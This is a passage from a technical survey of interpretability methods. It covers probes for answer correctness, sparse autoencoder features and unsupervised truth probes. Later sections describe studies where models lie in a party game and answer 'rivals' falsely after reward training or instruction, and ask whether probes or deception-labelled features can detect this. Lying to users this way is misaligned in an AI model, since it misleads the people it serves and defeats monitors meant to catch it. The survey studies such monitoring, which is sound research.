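Seo and colleagues attribute that lead to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Subtracting one AUROC from the other gives only a rough estimate, because AUROCs aren't additive and the two sources of information can overlap. A lead could also arise because Llama's state describes the question in more detail. With the topics kept apart, a much simpler measure did slightly better than the probe. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word, its probabilities for the first token of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.731.

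Part of the effect of topic comes from faulty marking. Some datasets list only one acceptable answer to questions that have several. For example, Daniel Bernoulli worked in both physics and mathematics, but one dataset lists only physics as his field. A model that answers "mathematics" is then marked wrong, and a probe can learn to associate that kind of question with error.

Dates can have the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. On such a benchmark, a probe that detects the year 2025 in a question will look like a probe for correctness. To fix this, the paper adds questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, so that an old date no longer implies a right answer. It also trains a classifier on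 the question's year, topic, length and keywords, and counts only the accuracy that the model's state adds beyond that classifier. According to the paper, probing studies seldom include this baseline.

### When simple baselines win

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. They compared probes on the models' states before the answer with a baseline that used four features of the problem, including the number of premises, the depth of the argument and the length of the prompt. The baseline beat every probe on argument structures absent from training.

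Reading the models' states after they had written an answer didn't help the probes either. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness for a 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.947, while the probe reached 0.818. The visible features worked well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize.

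The way researchers mark answers also affects the results. When Villuri and colleagues marked answers by keyword overlap, the probes scored high even on new structures (0.856), but the surface features scored slightly higher (0.870). Keyword overlap depends partly on how long and complete an answer is, so a probe can predict the mark by detecting those properties. Strict marking by two stronger language models cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

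The states may still have contained information about correctness. In a second task, Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a given conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on new argument structures. Neither topic nor the difficulty of the premises could explain this result, because each argument appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one. The model's answer couldn't explain it either, because it never varied.

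Some of that score came from the plausibility of the conclusion alone, since a probe reached 0.817 without the premises. But for edits that swapped who did what while keeping the same words, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This is strong evidence that a state can contain the correct verdict on a particular question when the model's answer is wrong. Most of this information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and shifting the threshold between them raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

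### Two answers to one question

Sampling several answers to the same question is a cleaner test, because the topic and difficulty are identical. But it doesn't work for a probe that reads only the question, because every sampled answer starts from the same state, so researchers have to read the state after the model has begun to write.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only runs in which the model had not yet stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules.

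At first the result looked impressive. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote (token confidence). But this comparison left out difficulty. Kirin generated 1,164 further questions and added six simple features to the baseline, including the length of the proof and the number of rules:

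| Predictor, second set of questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Probe on the model's states | 0.683 |
| All of them together | 0.734 |

The states added about 0.05 to the full baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The state at the end of the prompt, which a question-only probe would read, added 0.026 to the question features, and that interval also included zero. There is therefore little evidence on this task that the question-only state contains anything beyond difficulty.

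The result was different when Kirin compared answers to the same question. In 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe detects something about how the particular attempt is going that the question's difficulty can't explain.

The probe may be detecting haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier, but in only 52% of the others. A simple classifier using the text of the same 48 tokens matched the probe's 75% on the original 73 pairs, so finding this signal doesn't require the model's states. On GSM8K, the probe was right for 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

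*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on factual questions, which are closer to the Obama case. Its probe, trained on TriviaQA, reads the model's hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer, when the model has often already chosen an answer. The probe was well calibrated on TriviaQA, and its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.913 on a separate set of questions about named subjects. But among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the smaller Ministral-3-8B.

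When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as picking the most common one. They conclude that the probe mainly identifies which questions the model can answer. If a probe just before the answer has so little advantage over picking the most common answer, a probe at the end of the question is unlikely to reveal much more about which answer the model will give.

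### A probe for the given answer that finds the correct one

In an appendix to the paper, Kirin took a different approach and trained a probe on the same early states to predict which of the three options the model would eventually give. For 155 answers that turned out to be wrong, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model actually gave 17.4% of the time.

Aliasing makes this result less surprising, because about 88% of the answers in that set of questions were correct, so the model's option was usually also the correct one. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe's prediction matched each answer's own option only 54% of the time, close to chance. The probe had mostly learned the question's correct answer.

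In the MMLU experiment by Han and colleagues, by contrast, the probe for the final answer usually gave the model's own letter when the model was wrong. Timing may explain the difference. Han and colleagues read states throughout the reasoning, whereas after 48 tokens Ouro may not yet have made the mistake that leads to its wrong answer. Another possible reason is that the form of a logic question reveals its answer, so the probe can predict the answer before the model has worked it out.

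### What the model's own state adds

If a probe reads only the topic and difficulty of a question, another model's state should predict correctness as well as the model's own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, from its own state and from the states of the others. On ordinary test sets, the model's own state had no consistent advantage.

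However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so a signal that predicts Gemma's success also predicts Llama's fairly well. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that just one of the models answered correctly. For facts, the model's own state now did better in every comparison. When they added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage in AUROC on two of the three factual datasets was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. It was larger at the best layers and absent in the early ones. For mathematics there was no advantage.

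The test probably exaggerates the size of the effect. A probe on Gemma's state will have learned to use signs of Gemma's success, and on these questions Gemma's success always means Llama's failure. But this can handicap the probe only if Gemma's state contains information specific to Gemma, so the result still supports the claim that models hold some private information about factual questions.

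However, the private information could be about how familiar that particular model is with the subject, rather than about the answer. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns, and much of the predictive power for facts remained. Familiarity could therefore explain the advantage here, and also the transfer from trivia to cities and people.

Cheang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.69 for associated hallucinations, which may be the best estimate of how well a probe can predict correctness after accounting for familiarity. Part of that performance might still come from the relation in the question. For example, if the model makes confident errors more often about spouses than about parents, a probe could improve its score by detecting which one the question asks for.

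## What dictionary features respond to and what they cause

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's state into thousands of features without using labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance whether to look for the subject, the topic or the answer. They have to work out afterwards which of these each feature tracks. They usually judge this by the texts that activate the feature, but its effect on the model's output can be quite different from what those texts suggest.

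### Two directions for each feature

A sparse autoencoder encodes a state and then rebuilds it, so each feature has two directions. The one in the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which states activate the feature, and the one in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what the feature adds to the rebuilt state when it is active. Many recent autoencoders replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which keeps values above the feature's learned threshold and sets the rest to zero.

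Training penalises only the reconstruction error and, with weight $\alpha$, the features' total activity. Neither penalty mentions the model's answer. A component of the state matters only for its size, whether or not it affects the output. Suppose the state at the end of the Obama prompt has a component of length 10 for biography and another of length 2 for the planned answer, Chicago. If the two are at right angles and the dictionary has a unit-length direction for each, the best activation for a component of length $c$ is

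$$f = \arg\min_{f \ge 0}\,\big[(c-f)^2 + \alpha f\big] = \max(0,\; c-\alpha/2)$$

With $\alpha = 5$, biography gets an activation of 7.5 and Chicago gets 0. The autoencoder drops the answer even though the model is about to give it, because dropping it adds little to the squared error. These lengths are invented, and the same formula would give the answer the higher activation if its component were larger, as it may be near the top layer. But a topic usually runs through a whole passage, while a particular answer matters at only a few tokens, so a topic feature can reduce the error at many more tokens.

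A derivation by Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, points the same way. They start from a classic statistical model of documents, in which each document is a mixture of themes, and adapt it to vectors. Given a vector $D$ and a matrix $W$ of theme directions, the most probable mixture $a$ is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D-Wa\|_2^2 + \beta\|a\|_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

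Apart from constants, this is the training objective of a sparse autoencoder. The match requires several assumptions, such as each vector being the sum of many small contributions. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are better suited to finding themes in data than to controlling a model. However, they worked with vectors for whole documents and images, and they count any recurring component as a "theme", so a theme could be a planned answer. The derivation supports the claim that training doesn't favor answers, but it doesn't show that features represent only topics.

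### Names from activating texts

Dictionaries can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually ask a language model what the passages that most activate a feature have in common. The resulting name describes the feature's input. For example, a feature that makes the model more likely to write "Chicago" would be active just before that word, in passages such as "she caught a flight to", and the naming model might call it "air travel". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real feature that was active mainly on sentences about business competition but promoted words about war when amplified. Only the two facts together suggest that it represents the idea of war in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

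Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of naming features by their effects. One converts the decoder direction into vocabulary scores and gives the naming model the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The other amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. To test the names, they generated three sets of text, each with a different feature amplified, and asked a judge model which set fitted the name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with names based on texts that activate the feature, and 55% to 57% with names based on effects. Names based on activating texts were better for predicting which sentences would activate a feature, and combining the sources usually improved both results.

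The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. For 23%, the effect was a more general version of the input, and for another 23% the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. Poor descriptions can't easily explain these differences, since every description was accurate enough to pass.

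Automatic feature names can also be plainly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically named "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Input features and output features

To measure the two sides of a feature separately, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, converted its decoder direction into vocabulary scores and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens, $\ell$. They then collected $T$, the tokens on which the feature is most active in ordinary text. The *input score* is the share of $T$ that appears in $\ell$:

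$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. Let $\ell^*$ be the token in $\ell$ that the model then ranks highest, $r$ its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the rise in a probability weighted by rank:

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

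The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both. Output features become common at roughly the depth where Rana could first read the model's answer from its state, which was layer 26 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

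Two examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate amplification didn't make the model write about anything primary, and strong amplification made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to continue "She saw" with text about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

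If a feature that promotes "Chicago" is active at the end of the Obama prompt, that is evidence about the answer the model will give. A feature that detects the written word "Chicago" would not be active there, because the word isn't in the prompt. Both features could be labeled "Chicago", and neither would show whether Chicago is correct.

### How much output scores help with steering

An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found features poor at steering a model towards a chosen concept. Arad and colleagues repeated its test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with low output scores. The benchmark's score combines ratings of how well the text includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction:

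| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports an improvement of two to three times over AxBench's published figures. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also seems to remove concepts along with their features, in which case the higher average comes from easier concepts. The result is still useful for choosing features to steer with, since the score used for filtering needs only one pass through the model and no examples of the concept. But asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well.

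### Comparing the tokens a feature reads and promotes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, characterise features from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. For feature $i$ they compute two lists of token scores:

$$\text{read}_i = w_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}W_E^{\top}, \qquad \text{promoted}_i = \text{Norm}\big(w_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)W_U$$

$W_E$ holds the starting vector of every token, and $W_U$ converts a top-layer state into vocabulary scores. Tokens that score high in the $W_E$ list tend to activate the feature, and the feature makes tokens that score high in the $W_U$ list more likely as output. Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* on the input or output side if that side's top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

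In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers are semantic in what they respond to, but almost none are after the first third of the network. The share of features that are semantic in what they promote starts near zero and exceeds 50% in the final layer. In Gemma 2, both shares are high at the start and end of the network and lower in the middle, because the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

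This difference affects how well the earlier scores apply to other models. The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens in its decoder list. That works in Gemma, where the two sets of tokens are closely related, but in Llama it would probably miss many early features that detect particular words.

To check that the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama and measured the change in the score of each feature's top promoted token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For non-semantic features of matched size, active at the same position, it was between 0.02 and 0.13. They tested each semantic feature on the prompt where it was most active, so the effects in ordinary text may be smaller.

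On average, only about a quarter of Gemma's features were semantic in what they promote. This figure depends on thresholds that the researchers set at the median of one layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than the average itself. Features without a coherent token list may still have an effect, for example by changing where the next layer's attention goes. A feature that helps the model get from Obama's name to "Honolulu" might work this way, and neither of its token lists would show it.

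### Reading the topic of every token

If features mostly capture large and persistent parts of the state, the topic should be easy to read from them. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, tested this with TopicScope, a system that labels the topic of each token as a model generates it. Their 10,000 synthetic conversations covered seven business topics, such as healthcare and customer service, and the topic often changed within a single response. The detectors were small networks whose input, for the current and earlier tokens, was 150 features from each of the last ten layers of the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

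The researchers graded the detectors by macro-F1, an average over topics that penalises both missed tokens and false labels. Most scores were between 92% and 97%. In the smaller model, detectors reached 94% to 96% even when the researchers had simply kept the features with the highest total activity, without using any topic labels. The most active features therefore carry the topic, as the reconstruction argument would predict. The same shortcut worked less well in the larger model:

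| Input to the detectors, Gemma 3 4B | Macro-F1 | Detector size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the highest total activity | 87–92% | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Features that differ most between topics | 95–96% | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Raw states, no autoencoder | 95–98% | 7.6–20.7 million |

Raw states worked at least as well, so the advantage of features here is that the detector is smaller and people can look up its inputs. The detectors also transferred from the written conversations to Gemma's own responses. With well-chosen features, they assigned 90% to 98% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

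None of this measures whether an answer is correct. When Mallagundla and Patel replaced a passage with a different one on the same topic, the scores did not change. A topic monitor should behave this way, and the result suggests that it would give a wrong answer about a bill the same label as a right one. The features came from the upper layers, where many features promote output tokens. Even features that promote output tokens can indicate the topic, because a model that is about to write about invoices has to promote words about invoices, whether or not what it writes is true.

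### Answerability across datasets

A more demanding target is whether a question can be answered from the information supplied. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched a chat version of Gemma 2 for single features that predict this. They selected features on SQuAD, a dataset of passages paired with questions, some of which the passages don't answer. At layer 31, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, while a linear probe on the state reached about 0.9.

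They then applied the same features and probes to other kinds of unanswerable question. One set had equations containing a variable with no stated value. Another had questions about the age of a supposed actor, either famous (Gerard Butler) or unknown (Tania Scott). Several features, and the probe, did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on a second set of passages and did reasonably well on the actors, where the probe did badly. The features failed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

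The variation is expected, since each dataset makes questions unanswerable in its own way. In SQuAD, the questions that don't match their passage are nearly the same as those labeled unanswerable, so choosing the best feature on SQuAD can't distinguish a feature that detects mismatch from one that detects answerability. In the actor dataset, answerability depends on whether the name is familiar, which the entity-recognition features in Gemma already track.

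At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues also found features that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the actors, where the features selected on SQuAD had done worse. The search on SQuAD had missed these features. This leaves open whether the model has a general feature for answerability, and it means a user would need labelled examples from a new setting to choose the right feature for it.

### Are features better than ordinary probes?

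In the most extensive comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for features. They used 113 classification datasets, ranging from athletes' sports to logical entailment, and trained probes on up to 128 features of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested whether adding feature probes to a choice of five ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that feature probes wouldn't get credit for a lucky test result.

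With plentiful data, a feature probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly when feature probes were among the options. Feature probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced training data either. Ordinary probes also did better when the researchers corrupted some of the labels. Feature probes that used every token of the text initially beat ordinary probes on the last token in 19.6% of datasets, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too.

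Feature probes also transferred worse when the data changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, though its name refers to mentions of living rooms without limiting them to English.

Other studies have had better results. Mallagundla and Patel cite a personal-data detector at Rakuten that used features and transferred from synthetic training text to real traffic better than other probes. They also cite advice not to use a sparse autoencoder when the target is known in advance. That seems sensible for a monitor that predicts wrong answers, since its builders can label some answers and train a probe directly.

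### Features labelled "deception"

People are most tempted to trust a feature's name when it matches a danger they want to detect. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined features labelled as deception while models lied in a party game. The model secretly leads one faction, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

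In Gemma 2, features with names such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, about secrecy, was reliably active. The researchers also turned more than 100 features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, most of them chosen for names connected with deception or identity, but the model almost always kept lying. Suppressing a feature for bananas, however, did stop it from mentioning bananas.

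We would expect these results if the features' names describe the input they respond to. A feature named after texts about deception may detect deception as a topic, and the sentence "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception, even when it is a lie. Many such features could also be input features, which steer poorly regardless of their names.

But the experiment is too weak to establish this. The paper gives no activation figures, so a reader can't tell how inactive the features were. It has no matched game in which the model really is a Liberal, so that the same sentence would be true. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly" to win, so its internal state may reflect a legitimate move in a game rather than an attempt to mislead a user. Some of the other lies on which Gemma's features stayed inactive came from GPT-4 in an earlier study, so Gemma was only reading them.

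The steering results had exceptions too. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying, though it badly damaged the text. Amplifying a feature labeled as people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts it had otherwise answered honestly, so at least one feature with a deception label had some influence on lying.

In the second half of the study, DeLeeuw and colleagues report that features without labels could separate "deceptive" from compliant responses to 149 prompts about insider trading. They were actually comparing responses that carried out the trade with responses that refused. The features that differed most had names such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order naturally contains such material and a refusal mostly doesn't, so the features could separate the two without representing deception.

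### Cues that features make visible

The best argument for features is that they can show researchers what a dataset actually tests. Kantamneni and colleagues looked up the single most predictive feature for many of their datasets. One feature distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82 and was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the dataset and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe might therefore score well on this dataset without detecting writing style. Another feature, for strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78.

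Ordinary probes can also reveal such cues. When the researchers ran the ordinary probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most to punctuation. Features make the check easier because public websites already list the texts that activate them. Features also split the evidence into parts, so a researcher can remove a suspicious part. A language model ranked eight features by relevance to the task, and keeping only the most relevant raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks.

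A feature can also help reveal wrong labels. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to detect bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. Many of the disputed sentences were labeled grammatical but were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels, though an earlier check by native speakers had put the disagreement at 13%. Measured against the models' vote, the single feature was about as accurate overall as an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. But the feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, presumably because the probe had learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

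## Truth probes whose training labels fit several targets

An answer labeled correct is often also the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, the one it would endorse if asked, and the one its instructions call for. A probe trained on such labels may track any of these properties instead of truth. The labels also depend on people, who make mistakes and can't always check an answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to find truth in a model's states without labels.

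### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt is *contrast-consistent search*, from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It turns every yes-or-no question into two texts. One might ask whether Obama was born in Honolulu and end in "Yes", while the other asks the same and ends in "No". Exactly one of the two is true. The most obvious difference between their states is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average over all questions of

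$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Neither term specifies which text is true. Burns and colleagues therefore had to decide afterwards whether a high score meant "true" or "false", choosing whichever gave the higher accuracy.

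Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for their tendency to favour one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before each prompt to test whether the models would imitate them. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it seemed to have found the correct answer rather than the one the model gave.

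### Why any feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two terms do not single out truth. Divide the questions into two groups in any way at all, and let $h$ be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. For example, $h$ could record whether a question mentions a president. Now consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$:

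$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it outputs "Yes" for every question about a president and "No" for every other question. A second theorem starts from an existing probe. Replacing both of its probabilities $p$ with $1-p$ on a question reverses its answer to that question but leaves the loss unchanged, once an asymmetry in the loss's second term is corrected. So for any probe, there is another with the same loss and any chosen set of answers.

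The theorems do not establish whether a linear probe could express these functions, or whether training would find them. To test this, the researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

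Real datasets rarely contain anything so odd, but a milder version had the same effect. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Much ordinary text reports what somebody believes, so this failure could easily occur by accident.

### Normalising within clusters

It is surprising that "Banana" caused any trouble, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out when the method compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana", along directions of their own. The difference between the two states in a pair then contains $d + \Delta_{\text{banana}}$ or $d + \Delta_{\text{shed}}$, besides the part that depends on truth.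 Subtracting the average over the whole dataset leaves

$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{banana}} - \Delta_{\text{shed}}\big)$$

This remainder splits the questions cleanly into two groups, which is all the loss requires.

The proposed fix, *cluster normalisation*, first averages the two states in each pair. Averaging removes the information about which text was true but keeps the information about whether the pair contains "Banana". An algorithm then groups similar averages, and the method subtracts each group's means instead of the whole dataset's. With random words added, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77. A simpler method, which takes the direction of greatest variance, improved from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94.

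Cluster normalisation works well against distractors that sort the data into clusters, but Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate what the model represents as true from what it represents as a character's belief.

Consistency is also a weak test of whether an answer is right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 models pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A probe that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, but a probe that accepts only the false one is still consistent. They prove that, without labels, no set of verdicts can distinguish this reversal from a right answer. On three of their four datasets with such pairs, when probes on two different models accepted the same false claim, both also rejected the true one in 23% to 73% of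 cases. The probes were trained with labels for both claims in each pair, which probably encouraged consistent answers.

Adding a second model gives only limited protection against accepting false claims. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for two models' own answers at matched rates of acceptance. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as those of the answers (0.25).

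### The ally and the rival

Labels settle the matter only if the competing targets have different labels somewhere in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which they do not. The system prompt states a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The answer the game calls for is the *prescribed answer*, which is false whenever the user is a rival. Each trial also sets a new code for the reply, so that no letter always stands for the same value:

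| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter, if L means 0 and K means 1 | K | L |

Suppose a researcher has only honest examples and trains a truth probe on ally trials. The true value and the prescribed answer are identical on all of them, so this is a case of perfect aliasing. Training a probe for either target is the same calculation and gives the same scores. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the scores of random rival trials with true values 1 and 0, then

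$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to one in every model and at every layer, because of the labels alone. A probe with an AUROC near zero for truth therefore has an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer.

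Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same states. Someone who saw only the first number might have concluded that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

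| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

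The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from separating the two targets. People building a monitor may have no such examples of a deception they haven't yet discovered. The prompt also states the secret, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it.

Jayabahu examined the second limit with a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two queue lengths. In a Gemma model told to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. When the value was stated, the same probe could decode it by layer 4. This difference is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

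The last two rows of the table show that aliasing alone doesn't determine which target a probe will follow. The layer also matters, since in the models where the probe trained on ally trials ended up near zero, it had scored 1.000 at earlier layers. This fits Rana's experiments with answer centroids, where the model's own answer appeared late. When the model always gives the prescribed answer, as the reward-trained Gemma did to rivals, the given answer is a third target that these trials can't separate from the second.

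Checking the probe on additional honest examples wouldn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another version both classified every ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe had one of 0.986.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

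In ordinary question answering, nobody prescribes a false answer, but a probe's training labels can still fit both the correctness of an answer and the model's own judgement of it. A model might say that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked, confirm that this is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that the model accepts and right answers that it rejects. They came from questions about mathematics and film actors to which a model had given both right and wrong answers in repeated attempts. Lu used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and kept only confident judgements.

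Lu built the probe on one subject, by taking the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers, and tested it on the other. The states were taken at the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874, although the probe's labels contained no self-judgements.

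A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $d_c$ be the shift in the average state when an answer is right rather than wrong, and $d_s$ the shift when the model endorses it rather than rejects it. If the two shifts simply add, and the model endorses a share $r$ of right answers and $r'$ of wrong ones, the probe's direction is

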